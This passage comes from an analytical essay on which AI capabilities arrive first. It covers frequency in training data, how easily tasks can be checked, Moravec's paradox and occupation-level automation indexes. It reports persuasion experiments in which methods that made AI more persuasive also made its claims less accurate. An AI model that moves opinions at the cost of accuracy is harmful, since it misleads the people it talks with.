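The most striking recent result comes from programming, where two studies seem to contradict each other. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave models 80 short programming problems to solve in Python and in five "esoteric" languages, invented as jokes or puzzles. One of them, Whitespace, consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. GitHub, the main public store of code, lists about 685,000 projects under Python and between 11 and 2,028 under each esoteric language. The best models solved every problem in Python, but none solved more than 11.2% in any esoteric language, even with the language's manual in the prompt and several rounds of error messages.

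In a follow-up three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested models as agents on four of the languages. The agents could edit files, run their programs any number of times, and keep their work from one problem to the next. GPT-5.4 got close to full marks, after nearly failing the first test.

| Language | Projects on GitHub | GPT-5.4, best result from prompting | GPT-5.4 as an agent |
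|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

Scores in the prompting column do not follow language frequency. GPT-5.4 did best in Befunge-98, although Brainfuck has over twenty times as many projects. These languages are also difficult by design, so the drop from 100% in Python reflects both rarity and difficulty, and I doubt this benchmark can separate the two. In the counting argument's terms, *f* is small and *n* is probably large.

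In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, which the agents had hardly practised, the strongest ones often wrote a program in Python, which they had practised heavily, to generate the code. On one Brainfuck problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 characters directly and failed, then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-character output passed. When the researchers banned generators, Opus went from solving 64 of 80 Brainfuck problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 went from 79 to 29. A written description of the technique didn't help weaker models, but a small library of ready-made Python parts helped two of the three. With the library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 problems to 64.

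How often a task appears in text is a good guide to whether a model can do it unaided, but a much poorer guide to whether the model can do it with tools and time. A model may be able to do a rare task soon after it learns the common steps that make it up. A task that depends on an obscure fact or a skill nobody has written down can't be built up from common steps, although looking up the fact may help. Kandpal and colleagues found that giving a model a relevant document greatly reduced its need to have seen a fact often in training.

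### From rare skills to rare levels of skill

People often extend the argument from kinds of task to levels of performance. Text contains many examples of ordinary competent work, fewer of expert work, and almost none of work better than any person's. A model that learns by imitation should therefore reach median human performance first and expert performance later, then stall near the level of the best people.

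The first part of this argument is weaker than it sounds, because text on the internet is not a representative sample of what people can do. Lawyers and judges write most of the text about law, mathematicians write most of the proofs, and editors reject a good deal of bad work before it is published. Much ordinary work, such as calming an angry customer or noticing that a meeting should end, leaves almost no text. There could easily be more documents showing expert pharmacology than median shop management. A model also adapts to its context, so after the first page of a medical journal article, the most probable continuation is what a specialist would write. The training data are therefore better evidence for the order in which models will learn different tasks than for the order in which they will reach different skill levels.

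The claim that imitation stalls near the level of the best people needs qualifying, because a model can do better than the people it copies. Suppose 30% of writers answer a question correctly and the other 70% spread their answers evenly over 99 wrong ones. A model that copied them exactly would give the right answer 30% of the time and each wrong one about 0.7% of the time. If it instead always chose the most probable answer, it would always be right. This depends on mistakes being scattered. It fails when most people share a misconception, and it can't work when nobody has found the answer yet.

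Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes a more general objection in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Predicting what someone will write can be harder than writing it. One of his examples is a list that gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. Whoever writes the list only has to multiply 7,907 by 7,919. A reader predicting what follows 62,615,533 has to find its factors, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer if the primes are large enough. Similarly, scientists writing a paper have seen how their experiment turned out, while a model predicting the results section has not. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task does not cap the required intelligence at the level of the people who wrote the text.

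He is right about the task, but his point concerns a perfect predictor, while the quantization model describes what an imperfect one learns first. Lists of factored numbers make up a tiny share of text, so learning to factor large numbers would barely reduce the average error. Predicting the results of experiments would take enormous skill and reduce the error on only a few words per paper. By the counting argument, a model would learn such abilities very late, and in practice it could just spread its probability over the plausible results. Pre-training doesn't limit a model to human-level ability, but it only weakly pushes the model beyond that level.

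David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, draw a stronger conclusion in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that models are approaching the limit of what they can learn from human data in mathematics, coding and science, because new theorems and breakthroughs lie outside what people already know. To go further, a system has to learn from the consequences of its own actions. Imitating people can also pass on their mistakes. In their example, a system that learned from human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and would have had to interact with the world to learn otherwise.

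Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in a formal language. It started from around 100,000 human proofs and generated about 100 million more, with software checking its attempts. This is a strong example of practice going far beyond the supply of human proofs, but it comes from a field where a computer can recognise success, which matters a great deal for the order of milestones. The success of current models doesn't show whether Yudkowsky's view or Silver and Sutton's is right. Astra learned from both human work and practice before achieving its near-perfect score on research-level mathematics problems, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed.

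The effect of answer probability gives Silver and Sutton some indirect support. An original idea is, almost by definition, improbable text. If models make more errors when the correct answer is improbable, even on a cipher with only one solution, they should find it harder still to settle on an unfamiliar idea when they have no rule to check it against.

### Data made to order

The argument so far applies to a fixed set of training data, but developers can change the data. Collecting more web text of the same sort helps little. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large collections and found that they covered the same facts to a similar degree, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Adding examples of the missing skill directly is far more efficient. If a skill needs 1,000 examples and appears once in a billion passages, a developer would have to gather a trillion passages of ordinary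 text to teach it, or could pay specialists to write the 1,000 examples.

Commissioned examples therefore weaken the link between how common a skill is in text and when a model learns it. Cost and commercial value matter more, so models may learn a rare skill in tax law long before an equally rare one in heraldry. Sharma and Chopra chose their languages partly because no developer would earn anything by training a model to write Brainfuck. A forecaster applying the counting argument today would have to count the examples developers buy as well as published ones, and developers rarely disclose what they buy.

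Synthetic data, meaning examples that a model generates, are cheaper, but a model that samples freely from what it already knows will mostly reproduce common material, so developers have to steer it towards the rare skills. The model can restate a rare fact in many forms, which might well help with recall, and Calderon and colleagues mention self-generated questions and answers as one possible remedy. However, it can't supply a fact it never learned, and if nobody checks its output, its mistakes go into the next model's training data.

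Neither method can provide examples of better-than-human work. A developer can pay the best surgeon in the world to describe an operation, but there is no better surgeon to hire. Better examples have to come from a machine that tries many things, together with some way of telling which of them worked.

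## Checkable tasks before uncheckable ones

Suppose a model solves a kind of problem on 5% of its attempts. If it makes 64 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. An automatic check can pick out the right one, and training then makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. The model might now succeed on 8% of its attempts, and the next round starts from there. Imitation tends to stall near the level of the best people, but this method does not, because nobody has to write a good answer.

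The check has to be fast. If a person needs an hour to grade each attempt, grading a million attempts takes about 500 working years. A test suite that runs in ten seconds could grade them in under three hours on 1,000 computers.

The check also has to be reliable, especially when the task is hard for the model. Suppose a check passes every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. For a model that is right 5% of the time, 84% of the answers that pass are correct. If the check passes 10% of the wrong ones, only about a third are correct, and training mostly reinforces mistakes.

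### Go without human games

The rules of the board game Go settle who won, which provides a nearly perfect check on a program's play. Even so, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, started by imitating human players. Its designers trained a network on about 30 million positions from strong players' online games until it predicted the human move 57% of the time, and then had it play against itself.

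*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero learned Go starting from the rules and random play. In each position, a neural network suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning. A search guided by the network then simulated 1,600 continuations to find a better move than the network would have picked alone. After each game, the training algorithm adjusted the network to bring its suggestions closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network made the search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

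After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million self-play games, won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games and had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. The researchers also trained a network of the same design only on human games. That network predicted human moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day of training.

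When a Go program plays itself, one side always wins, so every game contains a success to learn from, however weak the program is. Most other checkable tasks offer no such guarantee, so language models need pre-training before practice can help.

### The verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), turned this reasoning into a general claim about which tasks AI will master. Many tasks are easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve and only moments to check. Other tasks are the reverse, and one of Wei's examples is a new diet of nothing but bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose but which would take years to test. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five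 properties that make a task trainable:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The check tracks the quality of the solution closely.
- The check can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

People can sometimes make a task easier to check by preparing for it. Reading a program to see whether it is correct is slow, but once somebody has written good test cases, checking any number of programs is quick.

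Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that nearly all of them were easy to check. But he points out that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular. That leaves few such benchmarks for comparison, so this evidence doesn't show how much worse AI does on hard-to-check tasks.

The word "solvable" matters too. Anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, but a wrong guess doesn't show how close it was. Factoring therefore has the first four of Wei's properties but lacks the fifth, and it remains impractical for large enough numbers.

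Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, writes in *Verifiability* (2025) that a system can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic score for each one. In the 1980s, the best guide to whether computers would take over a task was whether someone could write down the steps. He thinks the best guide now is whether someone can check the result. Where nobody can, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that skills learned on other tasks transfer. He therefore expects creative and strategic work to lag, as well as work that needs context and common sense.

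Developers also have to choose to train on a task. Karpathy made this point in a later talk, using the jump in chess skill between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as his example. Dubach summarises the talk in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. Karpathy thinks AI will eventually automate everything, and that verifiability mainly determines the order.

Differences in how easily tasks can be checked suggest an order for some capability levels where definitions do not. On the Levels of AGI grid, an AI need not be superhuman at one thing before it matches the median human at most things. But if that one thing is easy to check and much ordinary work is not, we should expect the superhuman ability to come first, possibly by many years. There is also little reason to expect progress in a checkable field to pause at human skill levels. AlphaGo Zero went from random play past the median player, the expert and the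 champion in a day and a half.

Some milestones in uncheckable fields may also look late partly because nobody can tell when a system has reached them. If experts can't agree on whether a psychotherapist did a good job, for example, they can't agree that a machine has matched the median therapist.

### Years of software work

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how a researcher ran AI agents on several large projects ("SWE" stands for software engineering). The agents worked almost autonomously, inside a program that coordinated them and kept them going. For the software projects, the researcher first spent an hour or two writing guidance.

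| Work | What the agents achieved, in human working time |
|---|---|
| Two software projects, each worth 3 to 30 person-years | 3 to 12 months of useful work on each |
| Small, fairly well-specified AI safety projects | Chunks worth a day to a few weeks |
| Improving an already well-optimised piece of AI research | A few days to just over a week of progress |

One of the software projects beat, or nearly beat, a commercial product in some respects, though it had bugs and missing features. The other looked likely to end up mostly worse than the best open-source equivalent. Both had low-quality code.

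From this and similar results, the researcher estimated that, as of March 2026, the length of software task that agents had a 50% chance of finishing was somewhere between a month and several years. This estimate covers only tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no new ideas. This time horizon is about 20 times the one on METR's own tasks, where the researcher had expected a factor of four. The horizon at 90% success is much shorter. These are one person's rough estimates, and nobody else can repeat the trial because the post doesn't name the software projects.

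Redwood Research's explanation is that the agents can write a set of tests and then keep improving their program against it. They still make poor decisions, but the tests expose many of these, and the agents can try again. Toby Ord's half-life model, in which an agent runs a constant risk of a fatal mistake, suggests how much this could matter. If agents catch and repair a share *c* of the mistakes that would otherwise be fatal, the risk is multiplied by (1 − *c*) and the horizon by 1/(1 − *c*). Catching 75% of these mistakes makes the horizon four times as long, catching 95% makes it 20 times as long, and catching 99% makes it 100 times as long. The model is too simple to be accurate, but it shows why horizons could lengthen very quickly once agents become good at spotting their own errors.

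Checking therefore helps both during training and while the model works. Redwood's researcher distinguishes tasks that the AI can check for itself, tasks that only a developer can readily check during training, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. The researcher thinks performance drops much more between the first and second kinds than between the second and third. If that is right, Wei's law emphasizes the wrong factor, because a good training signal would help less than a test that the model can run while it works.

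The agents did worst where progress depended on ideas. On the AI research task, they had trouble finding promising approaches and deciding how long to spend on each, and they mostly made small adjustments. The researcher expects that even within software, programs that depend on clever algorithms will be harder for them than programs made up of many separate pieces of routine work.

### Rating every occupation

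Programming is unusually easy to check. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) covers the rest of the US economy, using 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. The study used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, to rate how feasible it would be to train an AI on each task by reinforcement learning.

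The model first decided whether a task needs a human body. If it does, the task scores zero, as 43.9% of them did. The model gave each remaining task between 1 and 10 points on eight properties:

- how definite the check is
- how cheaply software can simulate the setting
- how much of the relevant information is available in digital form
- how little one instance differs from the next
- how few decisions depend on earlier ones
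- how often and how specifically feedback arrives
- how easily software can operate the tools involved
- whether the task leaves a product that someone can grade

If *S* is the average of the eight scores, the task's index is (*S* − 1)/9 × 100. A task that scores five on all eight therefore gets 44. An occupation's index is the average of its tasks' indexes, weighted by importance.

Data entry keyers score highest on the index, at 76, just ahead of proofreaders and payroll clerks. Forty-seven occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, score zero. Computing and mathematical jobs average 56, office support 53 and construction 8. By seniority, mid-level jobs score about 43, entry-level jobs 37 and executive jobs 34. These scores therefore don't support the idea that AI will learn jobs in order of seniority.

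The best-known older measure, by Eloundou and colleagues, instead rates tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take. Across all occupations, one version of it has a correlation of 0.91 with the new index, but most of that agreement comes from physical tasks. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink left them out, the correlation fell to 0.38. The older measure gives power plant operators and railway conductors low scores because they do little writing, but instruments record the results of their work and software can simulate it. It gives physicists, editors and writers high scores because a chatbot can save them time, but their output is hard to check.

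These scores are a language model's judgements. Rankings from two other models were similar, with correlations of about 0.97 across occupations, but models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. Nobody has yet compared the index with the tasks that AI has since automated.

Averaging is also a questionable way of combining the properties. A task with the lowest possible score for checking and full marks on everything else would get 87.5, higher than any occupation, even though nobody could tell the system whether it had done well. Few real tasks have such uneven scores, because the eight scores mostly rise and fall together. But mental health counsellors score slightly above the median, although Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink give psychotherapy as an example of work that is hard to verify. Taking the lowest of the eight scores, or multiplying them, would fit the argument better.

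### The cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result as separate quantities. Their cost to automate is

*H* / (*K* × (*A* + *P*)),

where *H* measures the task's complexity, *K* is computing power, *A* is public knowledge and *P* is proprietary data. Their cost to verify is

*w* × *t* / *S*,

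where *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is the time before the outcome shows and *S* is the expert's experience. Ten times the computing power cuts the cost of automating by a factor of ten and leaves the cost of verifying unchanged. The delay *t* ranges from milliseconds for an error in a program to years for a venture capital investment.

Firms will automate a task when doing so costs less than human labour, and can afford to verify the result when checking it costs less than the task is worth. Chat, image generation and short pieces of code meet both conditions. The worrying tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and Catalini and colleagues expect these to include many long, high-stakes jobs for AI agents. People keep the tasks that are hard to automate, whether or not anyone can verify the results.

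Wei would expect hard-to-check tasks to be hard to automate, but in this model the cost of automating doesn't depend on checking. The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate checking in training from checking in use. A developer can pay experts to grade 10,000 practice attempts and spread the cost over millions of later uses. A law firm using the finished system has to check each contract or accept some bad ones. AI could therefore learn to do a task long before anyone can safely rely on it. Catalini and colleagues offer a theory, not data, and their conclusion assumes that more computing power does not make checking cheaper. They argue that using AI to check AI gives false confidence, because both are likely to miss the same errors.

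### Persuasion, fiction and faulty tests

Persuasion looks like a good test of the argument, since people disagree about what makes a good case and no program can grade one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after talking to a human or an AI. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed their agreement, compared with a non-political chat.

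| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best tenth or so from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. In the fourth experiment, AI raised average donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for canvassers who had worked for a firm that used to raise money for the charity. After a median of ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

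Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. It replied almost at once with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. A tie is still expert-level performance in a field with no agreed standard of quality, so it counts against a strict reading of the verifier's law.

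Persuasion can be checked, at least in part. An experimenter can measure how far someone's opinion moved within minutes, and with enough participants the noise averages out. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used such measurements to train a model that predicted how far each possible reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, a chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. Although the predictions were noisy, this made open models 2.3 points more persuasive. Training the models to copy the 9,000 most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable effect.

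But the score measured only part of what people want from an argument. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. In the 2026 experiments, participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. A system trained on changes of opinion would get better at changing opinions, whether or not it left people better informed.

Fiction fits the argument better. Karpathy lists creative work among the tasks that lag, and writers score much lower on Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index than on the older measures. Readers disagree about quality, and a novel takes hours to judge. Developers could train a model on readers' ratings, as they could on changes of opinion, but it would learn to write what those readers rate highly on a quick reading. This kind of training would be much easier for short poems than for novels.

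Even in programming, checks can be wrong. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, in February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that the audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, out of 500 in the set. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions, so a model that always wrote correct code could still have lost up to 16% of the marks. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. Models became much better programmers while developers were using this benchmark, so an imperfect check doesn't rule out progress, but it makes the dates of milestones less certain.

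### Whether the skills carry over

If practice on checkable tasks also improved uncheckable work, AI would become good at uncheckable work soon after checkable work. Redwood's researcher doubts that such practice reliably helps. The researcher suggests that a model gets "taste", meaning good judgement in cases that aren't straightforward, mostly from pre-training, or from reinforcement learning in the same field. Progress in pre-training is perhaps two or three times slower than AI progress overall. This is an informed impression, and nobody has measured taste well enough to test it.

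Calderon and colleagues found that models recalled facts better when they reasoned before answering. Developers may well have trained on trivia directly, since the answers are easy to check, so the improvement is not necessarily a sign that the reasoning training they are known to do on mathematics and code transfers more widely.

The persuasion experiments offer a better test, because ordinary commercial training is unlikely to target opinion change. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training. The March 2025 version moved opinions by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger. Training for other purposes evidently made the model more persuasive. Since OpenAI hasn't published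 what it changed, the cause could have been practice on checkable problems or feedback from users, who may have preferred more forceful answers.

Models can also use checkable work to make up for poor judgement. When Redwood's agents chose experiments badly, the researcher often compensated by having them complete the project much more thoroughly, which meant a lot of extra low-value work. This is practical when experiments are cheap. When each attempt is expensive, as with a large training run, somebody has to choose well the first time, and the researcher thinks AI is at least several years from matching the best human experts at that.

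## Does difficulty for people predict difficulty for machines?

Tasks that people find easy can be harder for machines than tasks people find hard. AI could prove theorems before it could fold laundry, for example. This can surprise people, who tend to judge a task's difficulty by how hard they find it. The pattern is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, in a passage that Arvind Narayanan quotes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was "difficult or impossible".

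If the paradox holds, part of the usual order of milestones is reversed. A machine could be an expert at work that few people can do and still be worse than a toddler at things nearly everyone can do. AI might then beat experts at most office work before it matches a typical person at everything.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. The sensory and motor parts of the human brain have evolved over about a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Reasoning feels hard because it is new to our species, while people see and move so well that they don't notice how difficult it is.

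### What the brain has to start with

Ege Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, partly accepted this explanation but found it inadequate. For example, basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, started instead from estimates of the brain's resources.

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each fires between 1 and 100 times a second. If each firing counts as one arithmetic operation, the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^16 operations a second, about as many as a single H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so training an adult brain takes between 10^23 and 10^25 operations.

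The genome is too small to store the strengths of the brain's connections. Storing one byte for each synapse would take 100 terabytes, and Erdil estimates that the human genome contains about 400 megabytes of information, 250,000 times less. Genes can specify the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, but each person has to learn the connection strengths. Erdil concludes that evolution is comparable to designing a neural network and its training method, not to training the network.

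Leading AI systems already use more computation than a brain does, and much more data. If they also learned as efficiently as a brain, they would be superhuman. The brain must therefore have better algorithms for some tasks, though not all, since a language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer complex questions about them fairly accurately.

Erdil expects the brain's algorithms to be best at skills that were under strong selection for a long time. Natural selection is slow, and even in bacteria exposed to antibiotics, resistance can take hundreds of generations to become common. Seeing and moving are old skills that survival depended on. Communication is old too, but being good at it brings little advantage when everyone else is bad at it. Abstract reasoning is too recent for selection to have refined it much. So AI should overtake people earliest at skills that evolution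 has barely improved, especially where developers also have far more training data than a person encounters in a lifetime.

### Predicting the order from the gap between people

Erdil also proposes a way to tell which skills evolution has refined. Heavy selection leaves people much alike. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as somebody else's, but one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another. People often judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of the rest, so they think chess is harder than language and language is harder than controlling muscles. Erdil thinks the true order is the exact opposite. His rule is to compare people with equal training and to expect earlier automation where the gap between the median person and the best is wider. He applies it together with other considerations:

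| Work | Age of the skill | Gap between typical and best people | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract parts of mathematics and science | New | Large | Scarce, but people or models can produce more |
| Software engineering | New | Substantial | Abundant |
| Novels, music and digital art | At most as old as language | Large | Abundant |
| Parts of senior management that people can do remotely | Very new | Massive | Probably a severe shortage |

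He expects AI to automate these, at least partly, before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons, which requires perception and dexterity. He doesn't rank the four against each other. In management, he expects AI to make people more productive but not replace them, for social and legal reasons. He also distinguishes work that needs dexterity from work that people merely do in person. Teachers and pharmacists, for example, usually work face to face, but their jobs need little complex movement.

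Erdil calls the gap between people one signal among many, and it can mislead. Footballers with the same years of training can differ enormously in what they achieve, and a large gap suggests that machines will master football early. But football depends on perception and movement, which Erdil expects machines to master late. He could reply that all footballers run and see about equally well, and that a match magnifies small differences. But the same might be true of mathematicians, and then the tenfold gaps between them would be weak evidence about evolution.

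A follow-up, *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), argues that forecasters should rely on this kind of reasoning for tasks that AI can't yet do at all. Extrapolating from current abilities has a poor record for such tasks. For example, the AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do did not mention answering questions, programming or generating images. The brain, by contrast, proves that a certain amount of computation and data is enough for any mental task that people perform, if the algorithm is good enough.

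Erdil derives a probability from this. He assumes that finding such an algorithm takes between the computation developers have already used, which he puts at 10^26 to 10^30 operations, and 10^45, his upper limit for what evolution could have used. He also assumes that every power of ten in that range is equally likely. A thousandfold increase in computation by 2030 would then cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 powers, a chance of roughly 16% to 20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be higher than 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that all the powers of ten are equally likely, for which he gives no evidence.

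### Scoring occupations by the theory

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, turned Erdil's argument into scores for the US labour market. Three language models rated about 19,000 tasks from O*NET as 0, 1 or 2 on four properties, with 2 meaning easiest to automate. The properties were how much performance varies among equally trained professionals, how many digital examples exist, how little the task depends on tacit knowledge (know-how that people struggle to put into words), and how small the brain's natural advantage is. A task's score is the average of its four ratings, and an occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, with core tasks counting double.

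Management, science and engineering came out as the most exposed groups, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers scored highest among individual occupations, while riggers and power-line installers were near the bottom. Better-paid occupations tended to score higher. Schaal considers the results highly consistent with Erdil's predictions.

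The results for manual work were almost predetermined, because Schaal instructed the models to score the brain's advantage as zero for any task that needs significant physical manipulation, such as plumbing repairs. The models also guessed how much professionals differ, since nobody measured the workers. The index shows what Erdil's theory implies for each occupation, but it doesn't test the theory.

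Scores for tacit knowledge were also negatively correlated with scores for the other three properties, so the average obscures conflicting scores for senior professionals, whose work is recent in evolutionary terms and rich in data but relies heavily on unwritten know-how. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, who rated how easily AI could practise each task, scored executive jobs below entry-level ones. Their categories differ from Schaal's, but the arguments from evolution and from checkable feedback seem to lead to opposite predictions about managers.

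### Narayanan's objections

Narayanan's first objection is that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. The result would depend on the sample, and the tasks AI researchers discuss are unrepresentative. Researchers have no reason to mention tasks that are easy for both, such as judging an image's brightness or playing noughts and crosses. They also say little about tasks that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. That leaves tasks that are easy only for people, which are good tests of progress, and tasks that are easy only for machines, such as searching the web, which can be made into good products.

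Leaving tasks out in this way can create an apparent paradox where none exists. Suppose 100 tasks fall evenly into the four groups, so that difficulty for people doesn't predict difficulty for machines. If researchers discuss all 50 tasks in the two mixed groups but only one in five of the others, the two kinds of difficulty have a correlation of −0.67 across the 60 tasks they discuss.

His second objection is to the evolutionary story. According to Narayanan, Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, a planner from the 1970s that solved problems like stacking blocks. Such programs work in closed domains like chess, where all the rules are known in advance. They fail in open domains, such as law or scientific research, which require common sense. Common sense is supposed to be easy for people and hard for machines, so reasoning in open domains isn't easy for machines either. Narayanan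 speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a system could learn without the older abilities it depends on.

He thinks the real limits may have nothing to do with biology. Nobody can check legal arguments quickly and reliably, and neither an AI nor a human doctor can reason far beyond what medicine currently knows.

Narayanan's third objection comes from computer vision, which people used to give as an example of the paradox until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012, when researchers began training deep neural networks on graphics chips. Most of the underlying ideas already existed when Moravec published his book. Narayanan thinks a similar breakthrough could happen in robotics at any time. He also thinks belief in the paradox has made people too alarmed about superhuman reasoning and too relaxed about robots.

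He would prefer that we stop trying to predict which capability comes next. He argues that society has plenty of time to respond to technologies as they appear. Electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories, and the self-driving car company Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. Responding as technologies appear may be good advice for governments, but it doesn't help us decide whether the expected order of milestones is right.

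### Which parts of Erdil's argument survive

The sampling objection is stronger against the popular slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines than against Erdil's argument. Erdil wrote that the two kinds of difficulty are at best weakly correlated, and he explicitly rejected the idea that they are unrelated. His argument also starts from estimates about the brain, although his examples of tasks that are hard for AI come from the same filtered list that Narayanan criticizes.

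The history of computer vision is a bigger problem for Erdil's account. Animals have depended on sight for hundreds of millions of years, so the account suggests that machines should master it after language. But object recognition began improving rapidly around 2012, about ten years before ChatGPT. Erdil can answer that developers had many photographs to train on, and that his account allows data to make up for inferior algorithms. That is a fair reply, but it means that data can outweigh evolutionary age, so a forecaster needs to know what data is available before relying on age.

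Narayanan's distinction between closed and open domains weakens the case for the top of Erdil's list. Leading models now score close to full marks on research-level mathematics problems, as Erdil would expect, but Redwood Research's agents had trouble deciding which research ideas to pursue. Choosing a research question is just as new in evolutionary terms as solving an equation, so the difference can be explained by how easy solutions are to check but not by evolutionary age.

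It is still sensible to say that machines generally do best where they have more data than people and where the brain's own algorithms are not especially good. The forecast that software comes before plumbing also holds up, though the arguments from data and from checkable feedback would have led to the same forecast. The evolutionary argument is more informative where it disagrees with them. Erdil expects AI to become good at novels and management fairly early, whereas someone who thinks that checking matters most would expect both to come late. According to Mollick, Anthropic's newest model wrote working games from one prompt but an unpublishable paper, which slightly favours the second view.

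### Comparing human and machine difficulty

Researchers have tested smaller versions of the question, mostly with puzzles and exam questions. The largest of these early studies, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks in five areas, phrasing each request 15 ways. For each area, the researchers found a measure that matched people's sense of difficulty, such as the number of carried digits in a sum, the length of an anagram or the obscurity of a city. They converted these measures to a common scale, the percentage of average people expected to fail.

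Models were less accurate on questions that people considered harder, and the correlations were high in nearly every case. But every model family made some errors even on the easiest questions. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might still get 3,913 + 92 wrong. GPT-4's gains over its predecessor came mainly on medium and hard questions. People's sense of difficulty therefore predicted where models would fail more often, but models could answer some hard questions before they could answer all the easy ones. The comparison included no reasoning models, which may behave differently.

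Reasoning models also let researchers compare the time people take on a problem with the amount of intermediate text a model writes. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave puzzles of five types to 521 people and to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the main set of 100 puzzles, those that were harder for people than others of the same type tended to be harder for the models too, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. When Wang and colleagues pooled the five types, the correlations became negative, between −0.51 and −0.32.

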